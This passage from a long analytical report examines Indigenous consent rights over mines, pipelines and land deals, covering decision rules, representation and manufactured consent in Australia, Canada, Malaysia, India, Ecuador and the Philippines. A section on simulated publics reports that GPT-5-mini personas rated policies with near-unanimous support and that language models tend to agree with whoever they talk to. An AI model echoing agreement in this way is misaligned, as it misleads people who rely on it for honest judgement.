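Native title holders have less power to refuse than other landowners. A state can let a pastoral leaseholder start a cotton plantation on native title land after giving the native title holders notice and a chance to comment. It could not grant such a right over ordinary privately owned land without the owner's consent.

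The ALRC wants the tribunal to provide fair redress, including a share of the benefits, when it lets a project go ahead without consent. If the community in the model could expect an award of 50, the company would have to pay it 50 to settle. A government can therefore improve the community's bargain without granting a veto. But the tribunal would set the price, and a people that did not want the mine at any price could still end up with it. Native title holders could also apply for an early decision, according to an ALRC information sheet (2026), which might save a people sure of its answer some of the expense of negotiating.

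In his book, the political scientist Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, of Griffith University, develops criteria for judging the results of negotiations and applies them to 45 cases in which Aboriginal peoples bargained with mining companies. The cases come from every major resource region in Australia. The book also includes detailed case studies of a bauxite mine and a silica sand mine in Australia, and a diamond mine and a nickel project in Canada.

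The results of negotiated agreements vary greatly. *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada* (O'Faircheallaigh, 2021) compares economic benefits, influence over environmental management, protection of cultural heritage, and any legal rights a community gives up. Some groups gain substantial income, a significant role in environmental management, and more heritage protection than the law already provides. Others get little money and little help in limiting the damage. Some agreements also severely restrict a group's use of its procedural rights under general legislation.

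O'Faircheallaigh's explanation has shifted. In a 1995 paper, he wrote that Aboriginal communities' bargaining power depended in particular on the status of the land, which fits the first model well. Later, in *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry*, he attributed some of the variation in results to the legal regime, but found that results also differed widely under the same law and that some groups ended up worse off overall. By 2021, he argued that Indigenous political mobilisation, rather than the legal regime, is vital in explaining the differences.

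This is good evidence that a statute does not settle the default by itself. It fits the model better if the default means what would really happen after a refusal. When a community can only delay a mine, each extra unit of cost it can impose on the company raises the payment it receives by half a unit. A community whose protests and lawsuits could cost the company 60 would receive 30, while one that could impose a cost of only 10 would receive 5. If the fight would cost the company more than the mine earns, the community has a veto in practice.

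Mobilising takes money, unity and often years of work, so a legal veto probably matters most to communities that lack these. The effects of law and mobilisation are also hard to separate, because well-organised peoples are more likely to win better laws.

But the model can't be tested if every good agreement counts as proof of a strong default. To test it fairly, researchers would need to estimate before the talks how long a community could delay the mine, then check whether that estimate predicts the terms the community gets. They would also have to include communities that refused and never signed, because a veto may have been worth most in those cases.

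### Hold-outs

The right to refuse can also stop projects that would benefit everyone. Suppose a pipeline would earn a company 100 and cross the territories of ten peoples, at a cost of 3 to each. Any of them can refuse. The company pays the first nine peoples 6 each when they sign, twice their cost. It cannot get this 54 back, and the pipeline is worthless without the tenth people's consent.

The tenth people can therefore bargain over the full 100, and an equal split gives it 51.5. The company has then paid a total of 105.5 for a pipeline that earns 100. If the company expects this, it never starts, and all ten peoples lose payments they would have welcomed. The company could avoid a loss by making every payment conditional on all ten signing, but each people would still have a reason to sign last.

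The problem is milder when one company bargains with one people. Buchanan and Tullock expect two rational parties to reach an agreement eventually if both can gain from it, because each gives up its gain by refusing. Members gain more from holding out in larger groups, where each bears only part of the responsibility for a failure. A single people deciding about a mine on its own land is therefore the easiest case for a veto, provided the people has a workable way of deciding.

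It is hard to tell a hold-out from a sincere refusal. A people that would lose 120 from a mine may give the same answer as one that would lose 30 but wants a bigger payment. If the law let companies override hold-outs, companies would have a strong incentive to call every refusal a hold-out.

### How many people should have to agree

The same economists, Buchanan and Tullock (1962), offer a way to decide how much agreement a rule should need. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. That person expects two kinds of cost under any rule.

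External costs are the harms a person suffers from other people's decisions. For example, if any one resident could order road repairs at public expense, everyone would have their own street repaired and everyone's taxes would rise. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including strategic bargaining. They rise as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity, because each person then has a monopoly on consent that the others need.

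In a group of *N* people, the best decision rule requires *K* of them to agree, where *K* is the number that makes the sum of the two costs smallest. The illustrative figures below compare a rule on irrigation times with a rule that could take away farmers' land.

| Share that must agree | Decision costs | External costs, irrigation times | Total | External costs, loss of land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
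| 51 percent | 10 | 40 | 50 | 200 | 210 |
| 80 percent | 20 | 12 | 32 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 percent | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The best of the three rules is 80 percent for irrigation times and unanimity for the loss of land, even though unanimous agreement is hard to reach. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that change property rights and to accept less for most public services. Their reasoning gives some economic support to the sliding scale in the law on FPIC, which requires consent only for serious impacts.

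Requiring slightly less than unanimous consent can greatly reduce bargaining. Under some American zoning rules, 20 percent of the property owners in an area can block an exception for a neighbour, so at least 80 percent have to accept it. Holding out for an enormous payment is then risky, because an owner who turns down a reasonable offer can't be sure enough others will join the protest.

This solution is hard to apply to the pipeline. If consent from eight of the ten peoples were enough, the company could build across the other two territories against their owners' will. The 80 percent rule would be harmless only if the pipeline could go around those two territories.

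Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning also depends on people not knowing who will be in the minority. A people living above a nickel deposit knows whose land a national majority will vote to mine. Majority rule might minimise the burden on the average citizen while placing most of the total burden on the same few villages. The theory is more convincing as a guide to how a community should make its own decisions than as a reason to let the rest of the country decide for it.

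Requiring unanimity also protects whoever benefits from the default. If the logging companies with concessions on Saramaka land had to agree before the Saramaka got the land back, the companies could keep their concessions by refusing. Who has the right to refuse therefore matters as much as how many must agree.

AI could change the calculation by making agreement easier to reach. If AI mediators cut every decision cost in the irrigation example by five-sixths, the total cost would be 15 under unanimity and about 15.3 under an 80 percent rule, making unanimity slightly better even for irrigation times. But a mediator mainly saves meeting time. It does not remove anyone's reason to hold out for a larger share, and holding out accounts for much of the cost near unanimity.

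Asking fewer people is a simpler way to reduce the time and effort needed to reach a decision. Buchanan and Tullock recommend deciding in the smallest group that includes most of the people affected, since winning over 51 people out of 100 is easier than winning over 501 out of 1,000. If two canals draw on separate rivers, the irrigation authority could let the farmers on each canal vote on their own rule.

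## Who can consent for a community

A community's right to refuse is of little use if nobody can tell whether it has refused. Its members will disagree about most mines and most rules, so the community needs a way to decide who belongs, who speaks for it and how many must agree.

Whether a community consents can depend on who votes and how large a majority is required, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people live in a valley where a company wants to mine, and another 150 belong to the same people by descent but have moved to the city. In the valley, 40 want the mine and 60 don't. In the city, 120 want it and 30 don't. If only residents vote, they reject the mine by 60 to 40. If everyone votes, they approve it by 160 to 90. If approval requires two-thirds of everyone, the vote fails because 160 out of 250 is only 64 percent.

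Whoever chooses the rule may therefore determine the result. The members can't fix this just by voting on the rule, since someone must first decide who may vote. Most communities avoid the problem because they already have customs or institutions that their members accept. Outsiders have the most influence where these have broken down or where a colonial government replaced them.

### When a spokesperson's words count

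UNDRIP leaves the rules to each people. Article 18 refers to representatives "chosen by themselves in accordance with their own procedures", and article 19 tells states to consult through the peoples' own representative institutions. Neither explains what makes someone a representative. Lupin and Townsend, in *Indigenous collective Rights to Consultation and representative Speech*, offer an account that doesn't dictate how any people should govern itself. They distinguish speaking for a group from three activities that resemble it:

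- An anthropologist who reports that villagers favour a road is speaking *about* them.
- A villager who describes how herders see the road is speaking *as a member*.
- A charity that opposes the road for the villagers' sake is speaking *in their behalf*, as an advocate.

In all these cases, only the speaker is responsible for what she says. If the anthropologist is wrong, the villagers can contradict her without breaking a commitment. But when a spokesperson consents for the villagers, they have consented and are committed, much as a company apologizes when its press officer reads out an apology.

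Lupin and Townsend set two conditions for speaking on behalf of a group. The group must have authorised the spokesperson, and the spokesperson must know they are speaking for the group and accept the role, even if reluctantly. Authority can come from an election or custom, or from the group later accepting what someone said without a mandate.

A leader may also be able to speak for a community only on some matters, or only after its members have reached a decision. When Shell planned seismic surveys off the South African coast, it met several traditional monarchs and assumed that they spoke for their communities. Communities there, such as the Amadiba, require leaders to seek consensus first, and a court rejected Shell's assumption.

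The condition about knowledge and willingness protects individuals as well as groups. Consultants sometimes interview whoever is available and record the answers as the community's. This takes away the interviewee's chance to speak for herself and leaves the community with no say.

If a community is divided and has no agreed spokesperson, Lupin and Townsend hold that consultation has to wait. The state can't get round the division by talking to each faction or choosing a representative itself. It seems right that nobody has yet spoken for such a community, but in practice waiting gives any faction that prefers things as they are a reason to prolong the dispute.

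### Thresholds in India and Australia

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) summarises two consent rules in India's land acquisition act of 2013. In Scheduled Areas, which have large tribal populations and special constitutional protection, the government needs the consent of the gram sabha, the assembly of a village's adult voters. When the government takes land for a private company's project with a public purpose, 80 percent of affected families must consent.

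The act's 80 percent consent requirement counts only families that own the land or hold it through a government grant. It leaves out tenants and farm labourers, though the act treats them as affected for resettlement. If 100 families own the fields and 60 others work in them, 80 owning families are enough to meet the requirement, and they make up half of the 160 families whose living is at stake.

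A village assembly includes landless residents as well as landowners. The councils that considered the Niyamgiri mine were assemblies of this kind. A meeting needs a minimum attendance, or a handful of people could decide for everyone. Rules under India's Forest Rights Act set the minimum at half the assembly's members and require at least a third of those present to be women.

Australia's equivalent is the Indigenous land use agreement. Once an official registers it, the agreement binds everyone who holds native title in the area, including people who opposed it.

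| Rule | Who counts | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| UNDRIP, articles 18 and 19 | The people concerned | Through representatives it has chosen, by its own procedures |
| India, Scheduled Areas | Adult voters in the village | By a decision of the village assembly |
| India, land for private companies | Families that own the land or hold it by government grant | 80 percent must consent |
| Australia, land use agreements | Everyone who holds or may hold native title | By traditional process if their law requires one, otherwise by a process they adopt |

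The Australian rule is the most flexible. It follows customary law where that law covers such decisions, and lets people devise a procedure where it doesn't. But it sets no minimum turnout, and the people who adopt the procedure may just be those who attended the meeting.

### The vote on Adani's coal mine

The Wangan and Jagalingou people claimed native title over about 30,000 square kilometres of central Queensland. Adani, an Indian company, wanted to build the Carmichael coal mine on part of it. Under the proposed agreement, the Wangan and Jagalingou would consent to a project producing up to 60 million tonnes of coal a year and permanently surrender native title over as much as 2,750 hectares.

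Adani advertised a meeting in seven newspapers and mailed notices to people on the mailing list of Queensland South Native Title Services, which later certified the agreement. On 16 April 2016, 341 people registered at the meeting in Maryborough, all but one as members of the claim group. They first resolved, by 284 votes to none, that no traditional procedure governed such agreements and that a majority by show of hands would decide. They then approved the agreement by 294 to 1, with three abstentions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018).

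Of the twelve people who formally represented the claim, seven signed the agreement and five refused. In February 2017 a court ruled in another case, *McGlade*, that all of a claim's representatives had to sign. Parliament changed the law that June so that a majority was enough, and made earlier agreements that lacked signatures valid. The number of representatives who had to sign therefore changed after the vote.

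The five who had refused to sign went to court. Their witnesses said that the meeting was about twice as big as any they had attended, that they had never seen many of the attendees at a Wangan and Jagalingou meeting before, and that staff had let people register without checking their identity or ancestry. One witness reported seeing several buses arrive from Cherbourg, an Aboriginal community elsewhere in Queensland.

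The judge dismissed the case in August 2018 and considered most of this evidence irrelevant. The law required reasonable efforts to find everyone who held or might hold native title, so that nobody with a claim would miss the vote, but it did not require the organisers to keep out people with weak claims. An appeal failed in July 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2019) added that staff had assessed those attending as descendants of the group's listed ancestors, and that the opponents had not identified any ineligible voters.

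*Full Federal Court unable to investigate or remedy potential human rights breaches*, by Australian Lawyers for Human Rights, supports the opponents and notes that the appeal concerned only certification and registration. Engineering News' *Adani wins native title battle* reports that Adani attributed the case to "a very small minority" of the people.

The vote gives Adani some support. A meeting in 2015 had drawn about 180 people, roughly 160 fewer than this one. Even if all the extra attendees had been ineligible and voted yes, the agreement would still have passed by about 134 to 1. But several leading opponents stayed away, and a show of hands leaves out people who boycott the meeting. We can't tell what share of the people's adult members the 294 yes votes represented without knowing how many adult members there were.

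Queensland extinguished native title over 1,385 hectares in August 2019, and the mine began exporting coal at the end of 2021. That same year, a judge found that the claimants, whose claim had been renamed Clermont-Belyando, had not proved native title at all. The Federal Court of Australia upheld his decision in *Malone v State of Queensland* (2023), accepting that the group could not say with any certainty who its members were. The group had removed or reinstated ancestors on its list five times.

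Uncertainty about who belonged to the group did not prevent the agreement that helped the mine go ahead, but it later defeated the group's own claim to the land. The law treats the two differently because Parliament created these agreements for land where nobody yet knows who holds title, and wanted companies to be able to rely on them. Claimants can also gain, since they can negotiate benefits years before a court rules, and this group might otherwise have received nothing. Still, those who opposed the mine could not use the uncertainty to challenge the vote, and they then lost their land claim because of it.

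### Hereditary chiefs and elected councils

Coastal GasLink is a 670-kilometre pipeline that carries natural gas across British Columbia to an export terminal at Kitimat. By 2018 the company behind it had agreements with the elected councils of all 20 First Nations along the route, including five of the six Wet'suwet'en councils. Most Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs opposed the pipeline.

The two sets of leaders have different sources of authority. Canada's Indian Act created the elected councils, whose legal powers mainly concern reserves, the small areas the government set aside for First Nations. The hereditary chiefs lead 13 houses in five clans. The houses claim about 22,000 square kilometres under Wet'suwet'en law, and most of the pipeline's route through Wet'suwet'en country is on this wider territory.

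Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en and the neighbouring Gitxsan had already taken their land claim to the Supreme Court of Canada. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the court held that a community holds Aboriginal title collectively. It ordered a new trial on whether these peoples held title, but that trial never took place. When the pipeline company arrived, no court had established who could consent for the territory.

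The chiefs suggested another route, which the company turned down in 2014. Opponents later blocked access to the site, and the company got a court order against them. In December 2019 a judge extended the order and found that the Wet'suwet'en were deeply divided over the pipeline. Police cleared camps in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and in February 2020 sympathisers blocked railways across Canada.

In May 2020 the federal and provincial governments signed a memorandum with the hereditary chiefs, recognising that the houses hold Wet'suwet'en rights and title. The memorandum did not cover the pipeline, and elected leaders protested that the governments had excluded them. The company finished laying the pipe in late 2023, and the terminal exported its first cargo in mid-2025.

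Lupin and Townsend's point about limited authority fits this case well. An elected council could negotiate jobs and payments for its members, but that doesn't mean it could consent to the project on land outside its reserve. The hereditary chiefs have a stronger claim to speak for that land, but their authority also had critics. Three women with hereditary titles formed a coalition to seek common ground on the project, with money from the company and the province. Other chiefs then stripped them of their titles.

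The governments relied on the councils' agreements while the pipeline went ahead, but recognised the houses when negotiating about title. This was inconsistent because the pipeline ran mostly through territory that the houses claim, rather than through the reserves. Requiring both bodies to agree would have avoided choosing between them, but it would also have let the hereditary chiefs block income that five elected councils wanted for their members.

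### A forest agreement in Sabah

On 28 October 2021, officials in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, signed a Nature Conservation Agreement with Hoch Standard, a Singapore company. According to a letter from Human Rights Watch (2022) to the state government, the agreement covered 2 million hectares, starting with 600,000, and would last 100 years, with the option of another 100. The company would help sell carbon credits, which businesses buy to offset their emissions, and rights to other benefits of the forest, such as clean water.

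The deal covered more than half of Sabah's forests and was signed in secret, according to the journalist John Cannon. Mongabay's *Details emerge around closed door carbon deal in Malaysian Borneo* (2021) and other reporting made it public, and then someone leaked the text. Lang (2021) pointed out in *Leaked* that the company had no record of running forest carbon projects. Land Portal's *Sabah's 'green' land deal with private Singaporean firm raises red flags* reported that a supporter of the deal later defended a split of 70 percent for Sabah and 30 percent for the company, which the text did not explicitly state.

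About 54 percent of Sabah's 3.5 million people are Indigenous, and they belong to more than 33 recognised groups. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), supporters of the carbon deal argued that it needed no new consent because the forest was already protected and the communities had agreed to that protection at the time. Even if they had, that agreement did not cover letting a foreign company sell the forest's carbon for a century.

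A better argument for the deal is that Sabah has an elected government and an Indigenous majority, and that Jeffrey Kitingan, the deputy chief minister who championed it, is Indigenous. But voters had not authorized him to speak for each forest community on this matter, and belonging to one Indigenous people did not make him a spokesperson for all of them. The communities also couldn't have approved his actions afterwards while the agreement remained secret.

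In February 2022 the state's attorney general said the agreement could not proceed without the consent of Indigenous communities, Mongabay reported. The state government later reaffirmed its plans anyway. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2023) took up the allegation that nobody had properly consulted the affected peoples.

The deal has since stalled, which is different from being formally cancelled. Mongabay's *How a search for the truth stopped a contentious land deal* credits the site's own reporting, though the attorney general's opinion must have mattered too. In October 2025 Sabah's chief minister presented a new climate and carbon law that covers carbon rights and sets up a high-level council, according to Wu (2025), in *Hajiji*. Any future agreement will face the same difficulty, because no single body speaks for all of the more than 33 groups.

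### Members without a voice

A community can choose its representatives freely and still leave out many of its members. Canada's government once accepted only men as negotiators and made it illegal for First Nations women to take part in the councils it had imposed. Lupin and Townsend also cite Rauna Kuokkanen, who argues that disagreements about land are often between men and women, so a council of men may not represent women's views on a mine.

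The UN Expert Mechanism wants all parties to ensure that women, children, young people and people with disabilities are represented. James Anaya, the former Special Rapporteur, objected to governments and companies imposing gender balance on Indigenous institutions. Lupin and Townsend agree, and compare a male-dominated council to a company board with few women. The state may disapprove of such a board, but it can't appoint another one and deal with that instead.

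The comparison with shareholders is weaker than it looks, because a shareholder who dislikes the board can sell her shares, while a woman may have to leave her home to escape her council's decision. But Lupin and Townsend are right that it is dangerous to let the state choose who speaks for a community. A government that wants a mine could declare the council opposing it unrepresentative, then consult a group of women more likely to agree.

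A consent process can include women without letting the proponent pick them. Lupin and Townsend think a state may pay for a people's internal decision-making if the people wants this. The money could cover childcare, travel or a separate women's meeting. India's Forest Rights rules go further by requiring women to attend, without specifying which women. This rule still comes from outside the community, but it gives officials no power to replace an assembly they dislike.

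Distance and imprisonment also exclude people. If a meeting is held in one town on a Saturday morning, some members cannot get there, even though everyone is allowed to attend. According to Clayton Utz's *Validly authorised Indigenous land use agreements* (2019), an Australian appeal court has told organisers to consider whether native title holders in prison can feasibly take part.

### Panels, users and simulated people

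A ministry that wanted consent for an AI-drafted rule might ask an online panel. If it selected 1,000 people at random, their answers could be good evidence of what the population thinks. But the panel members could consent only for themselves, because nobody authorised them to agree to anything for the rest of the population. A better sample would not give them that authority, but the population could, by voting beforehand to let a randomly chosen assembly decide or by ratifying the assembly's decision afterwards.

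An AI company's users are even less suited to consent for a community. They might bind one another if they had freely agreed to settle certain questions by vote. But they could not consent for a benefit claimant who has never used the product and whose application it will assess, or for the people living next to the company's data centre.

Some researchers want each person to have an AI representative in deliberations. A person can certainly authorise one, within limits. The other condition is that the representative knowingly and willingly takes on the role, and it is less clear whether an AI system can do that. The simplest solution is to treat anything it agrees to as a draft until the person approves it.

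Simulated people have no one to authorise them to consent for a community. In June 2026 the Canadian government published its national AI strategy, *AI for All*. It reported consulting more than 11,000 Canadians, but they had volunteered, and critics complained that there had been no public debate. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) then simulated how adults with different skills might judge 20 policies from the strategy.

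They built 3,200 profiles from the answers of Canadians who had taken part in an international survey of adult skills. For each profile, the model GPT-5-mini took that person's point of view and rated every policy from 1 to 6 on how much the person would support it, how much it would improve adults' understanding of AI, and how likely the person was to benefit directly.

Of the support ratings, 99.5 percent were 4 or higher, compared with 56.4 percent for benefit and 35.9 percent for effectiveness. Among the 48 profiles of people who had never used a digital device, 90.4 percent of the support ratings were 4 or higher, but only 12.3 percent of the benefit ratings were. For a policy on Indigenous leadership in AI, every support rating was in the upper half of the scale, but only 0.4 percent of the benefit ratings were, so almost all the approval came from simulated people who expected to gain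 little from the policy.

Such near-unanimity is itself suspicious. The researchers also paired simulated people who had rated the same policy very differently and had them discuss it. In 91.6 percent of these conversations, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing with the first. Das and colleagues mention that language models are known to agree with whoever they are talking to, and the researchers' instructions may have added to this tendency. They do not treat the ratings as estimates of public opinion, and they say that simulations cannot replace consultation with Indigenous communities, displaced workers or people without digital access.

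Other tests cited by Das and colleagues had mixed results on how well models reproduce people's views. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans in 2024 and gave each transcript to a model. The model predicted participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and political groups when it was given interviews rather than only demographic descriptions.

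Models imitate people less well when given only a demographic description. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the opinions in models' answers differed substantially from those of many American groups, even when the models were told to answer as a member of the group. In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to portray a group as outsiders imagine it and to make its members sound more alike than they are. Newer models may do better, but a small community with few published texts will probably remain among the hardest to imitate.

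An average can also hide errors about a minority. Suppose a model predicts how 1,000 residents will vote on closing a pasture, and is right about everyone except the 50 herders who use it. The model is 95 percent accurate even though it is wrong about everyone who would lose their living. A national sample might not include the herders. In a country of 41 million, a sample of 3,200 profiles would include, on average, only about 0.4 members of a people of 5,000.

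Simulations can still help a drafter prepare. The simulated Canadians asked for paper forms, a staffed telephone line and in-person help, so that people without computers could use their rights. A ministry could take that list to people who have never used a computer and ask what is missing.

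## Capture and manufactured consent

Even when a community has agreed on who speaks for it and how it decides, someone may record consent it never gave. Manufactured consent is recorded agreement that a project's backers produce by selecting, paying, pressuring, misleading or inventing the people who agree. Six methods recur in mines, dams and land deals: choosing or creating the leaders who sign, paying people or withholding services, threatening or prosecuting opponents, repeating the consent process until it produces agreement, forging the record, and capturing the agency that certifies consent. Courts and official bodies have confirmed some cases, but the evidence for others comes from only one side.

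### Leaders, payments and threats

At Mount Canatuan in the southern Philippines, a Canadian-owned company wanted to mine gold on land that the Subanon people consider sacred. Their traditional leader opposed the mine. A newly formed "Council of Elders" then signed an agreement with the company, and the mine opened. The Gukom, a customary court of Subanon leaders, held that the council had no authority under Subanon law. The court was better placed than any outsider to decide this, but its finding did not stop the mine. Communities can dispute who leads them without outside involvement, but at Canatuan the body that signed was new and suited the company.

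Payments are harder to judge because a fair agreement also includes money. *Governance capture and socio-environmental conflict* (Gamu and Soendergaard, 2023) describes impact-benefit agreements, in which a mining company promises jobs, buildings or cash in exchange for acceptance. Companies usually negotiate these with selected local groups, without oversight by the state or anyone else. The agreements include non-disclosure clauses, so other villagers may never learn what their neighbours received. An agreement that a whole people negotiates openly doesn't have this problem.

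A proponent can also approach one household at a time. *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub* (Eco, 2026) gives the account of Mandor Matias, an Indigenous Ayta farmer in the Philippines. He said that in July 2026 employees of a state development authority visited him and asked him to sign a paper offering 30 pesos (about $0.47) per square metre for his family's three hectares. He refused because he thought a signature would count as accepting payment. He said nobody told him why the authority wanted the land, and he learned from social media that it was for a US-backed hub for artificial intelligence and semiconductor manufacturing.

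In 2002 Botswana's government put pressure on San people in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve by ending their supply of water, food rations and health care, and most residents moved out. In 2006 the country's High Court held by two to one that the government had deprived them of their land without their consent, but a different majority held that ending the services had been lawful. A government can therefore use lawful means and still fail to obtain valid consent.

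Prosecuting a project's opponents can silence them while leaving its proponent with a defence. Bernardo Caal Xol, a Q'eqchi' Maya teacher in Guatemala, went to court over hydroelectric dams that the state had approved without consulting his people. The Constitutional Court agreed in 2017 that the state had failed to consult them. The next year, another court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison for robbery and unlawful detention, which he denied. Amnesty International found no evidence for the charges and called him a prisoner of conscience. The claim that prosecutors were punishing him for his activism is credible but remains an allegation.

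Philippine officials and soldiers sometimes publicly accuse activists of belonging to the communist insurgency, a practice known as red-tagging. The country's Supreme Court has held that red-tagging threatens a person's rights to life, liberty and security. Prencess Wil Gumotao, a Tagakaulo student, asked how anyone could consent freely while facing such accusations (Bustamante, 2026, *Indigenous groups wary of weakened protections in new FPIC guidelines*). In November 2026, two Catholic bishops called for investigations into alleged harassment of Indigenous people in Nueva Vizcaya and Quirino provinces (Damicog, 2026, *Bishops seek probe into alleged rights abuses against Indigenous peoples*). The allegations have not yet been investigated.

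### Asking again in Ecuador

Asking repeatedly works because a "yes" lets the project begin, whereas a "no" only ends that round. Suppose a community has a 20 percent chance of approving a mine each time someone asks, perhaps because attendance at meetings varies. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one yes in five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, even if nobody changes their mind.

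Opponents of the Loma Larga mine in southern Ecuador accuse its backers of something like this. In August 2023 a provincial court suspended the project, owned by the Canadian company Dundee Precious Metals. It ruled that nobody had properly consulted the Indigenous community of San Pedro de Escaleras or held the required environmental consultation. The Constitutional Court upheld the suspension in February 2024. On 19 May 2025 the Ecuadorian Chamber of Mining announced that "100%" of San Pedro's inhabitants had approved mining.

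Opponents reply that only a select handful of people took part. The Cuenca Water Council, a local environmental group, denies that there was any prior consultation of San Pedro. It also alleges that the 2024 environmental consultation involved three farmers' groups linked to the company, with fewer than 70 members in total, instead of tens of thousands of water users. Herrera reports these claims in *Communities, environmental groups voice concerns about controversial consultation process approval*, written for MiningWatch Canada, which campaigns against the project. To check the "100%" figure, an independent body would need a list of San Pedro's adult residents and a record of who was asked.

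People in the area had already voted against mining in the parish of Victoria del Portete in 2011, in Girón in 2019 and in Cuenca in 2021. The head of the parish government, whose territory includes San Pedro, said in December 2024 that the matter was settled. His argument is strong but incomplete, because San Pedro is a separate community that could disagree with the city of Cuenca, and a court had ordered that it be asked. The more serious doubt is about who answered on San Pedro's behalf. In October 2025, after a huge protest march in Cuenca, the government revoked the mine's environmental licence, so the recorded approval did not secure the project.

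### Disputed resolutions in Hasdeo Arand

Hasdeo Arand is a large forest above coal deposits in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh. A power company owned by the state of Rajasthan holds the Parsa coal block there and hired the Adani group to develop and operate the mine. Indian forest rules call for the consent of village assemblies, so the mine's application relied on resolutions from the assemblies of Salhi, Hariharpur and Fatehpur.

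Villagers say their assemblies never agreed to give up the forest. They say the meeting at Salhi ended without a decision to do so, and someone wrote the consent into the minutes afterwards. In October 2021 hundreds of people walked about 300 kilometres to the state capital to demand an inquiry. The central government gave final forest clearance within days of their arrival.

In 2024 the Chhattisgarh State Scheduled Tribes Commission, an official body that examines complaints by tribal people, concluded that the resolutions were fabricated and recommended cancelling the clearance. State officials and the mine's backers have defended the approval process. The finding carries much more weight than an accusation by campaigners, but it is not a court judgment, and the commission can only make recommendations. Workers began felling trees for the mine that October under police protection.

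### The Philippine commission and its two roles

The Philippines has one of the strongest consent laws on paper. The Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 defines free, prior and informed consent as a consensus of all members of a community, reached under their own customary law and without outside interference. It bars government agencies from granting a mining permit or other concession on ancestral land until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples (NCIP) has certified this consent.

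The commission is therefore both the main agency for enforcing the act and the issuer of the certificates that companies need. Chambers' *Mining 2026*, a legal guide for investors, explains that an applicant needs either a Certificate of Non-Overlap, which states that the project lies outside ancestral land, or a Certification Precondition, which states that the community has consented. Anyone who wants a project approved has good reason to influence the commission, since persuading one agency is easier than persuading hundreds of families.

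Contact between the commission and companies is routine. On 13 May 2026 executives of PMDC, a state-owned mining company, visited the commission's chair to discuss consent for their projects. She told them that new guidelines would make the process more efficient, which the company called a welcome development for the whole industry (PMDC, 2026). A week later the commission certified the company's copper and gold exploration project on almost 8,800 hectares in Iligan City (PMDC, 2026). The visit shows how much easier it is for a company than for a remote village to get a meeting with the commission's chair. The sequence does not show that anyone acted improperly, because the consent process had finished before the certification.

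Indigenous petitioners in Kalinga province allege that the government approved a mining agreement in March 2024, six months before the commission certified consent, according to the Daily Tribune's *Kalinga IPs seek cancellation of mining permit over ancestral land* (2026). If the dates are right, the certificate came too late to serve its purpose.

### The Kaliwa Dam

The Kaliwa Dam east of Manila is the best-documented Philippine dispute. The Metropolitan Waterworks and Sewerage System (MWSS), a government agency, is building it to supply the capital with 600 million litres of water a day. Manila is short of water, and officials first proposed the dam in the 1970s. But the reservoir would flood land of the Dumagat-Remontado people. The government signed a loan of about $211 million with a Chinese state bank in 2018, before the communities had given their recorded consent.

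In December 2019 the commission held the last consensus-building meetings and the communities supposedly adopted a written resolution of consent. The Commission on Audit, which checks the government's spending, examined the resolution from the town of General Nakar and listed its defects:

- No tribal leader or elder had vouched for the identity of the people who signed.
- The signatures had no dates, so auditors could not tell whether people had signed during the meetings or before them.
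- The meetings took place on 9 and 17 December, but the list of signatures was dated 19 December.
- Nobody had stated how many pages the document had or confirmed that the signatories understood its legal effect.
- No notary had certified the document.

MWSS submitted no resolution for the Indigenous communities around Tanay. Inquirer's *Questions over Kaliwa Dam Project* reported that the auditors called the consent "defective and doubtful". They did not find that anyone had forged a signature. A genuine signature can lack a date, but an investigator would need the missing details to tell a genuine list from a false one.

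The auditors also found that the resolution did not comply with the commission's own rules, according to Manila Bulletin's *COA questions technicalities in Kaliwa Dam project* (2020). MWSS answered that protests by interest groups had hampered the process and that it was still working with the commission on certification. In their next annual report, the auditors found that construction had continued without the required permits, according to Inquirer's *Construction of Kaliwa Dam pushed through even without permits* (2021).

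In March 2021, some congressmen asked for a special audit of 20 million pesos that MWSS had paid to a Dumagat community, warning that it might have been "grease money" to soften opposition, according to Manila Bulletin's *COA audit sought on P20-M released by MWSS to Quezon tribal group* (2021). The request does not prove that the payment was improper, since a dam builder may also owe a community legitimate compensation.

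When MWSS sought approval from Indigenous communities in 2019, it said the dam would not flood the village of Daraitan. Its own later assessments contradicted this. Conchita Calzado, a leader in General Nakar, told PCIJ (2024), a centre for investigative journalism, that her people were not against development but that "the way our consent was acquired is wrong". Security forces have restricted access to the site since 2020. By October 2024 the project was 24 percent complete.

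### New guidelines in 2026

The commission has adopted new consent guidelines, which replace NCIP's *The Revised Guidelines on Free and Prior Informed Consent (FPIC)* (2012). It consulted on a draft in November 2025 and announced on 1 May 2026 that it had approved the revision, but it did not immediately publish the text. As late as 23 July, Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *The looming FPIC Guidelines is an existential threat to Indigenous Peoples’ rights* (2026) called on the commission to halt the guidelines' "impending" promulgation. The commission then published them as Administrative Order No. 3, Series of 2026, and by mid-October was training field staff to apply them, according to Guanzon's *A law for the Lumad at 29* (2026).

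The biggest change is that the required form of consent now depends on how the commission classifies a project. An April 2026 draft had the commission's regional director make this decision. Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *On the Draft 2026 Rules and Procedure* sets out the four categories in that draft:

| Category in the draft | Examples | Whose consent counts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Large mines and power projects, relocation of residents | Household representatives, possibly by majority vote |
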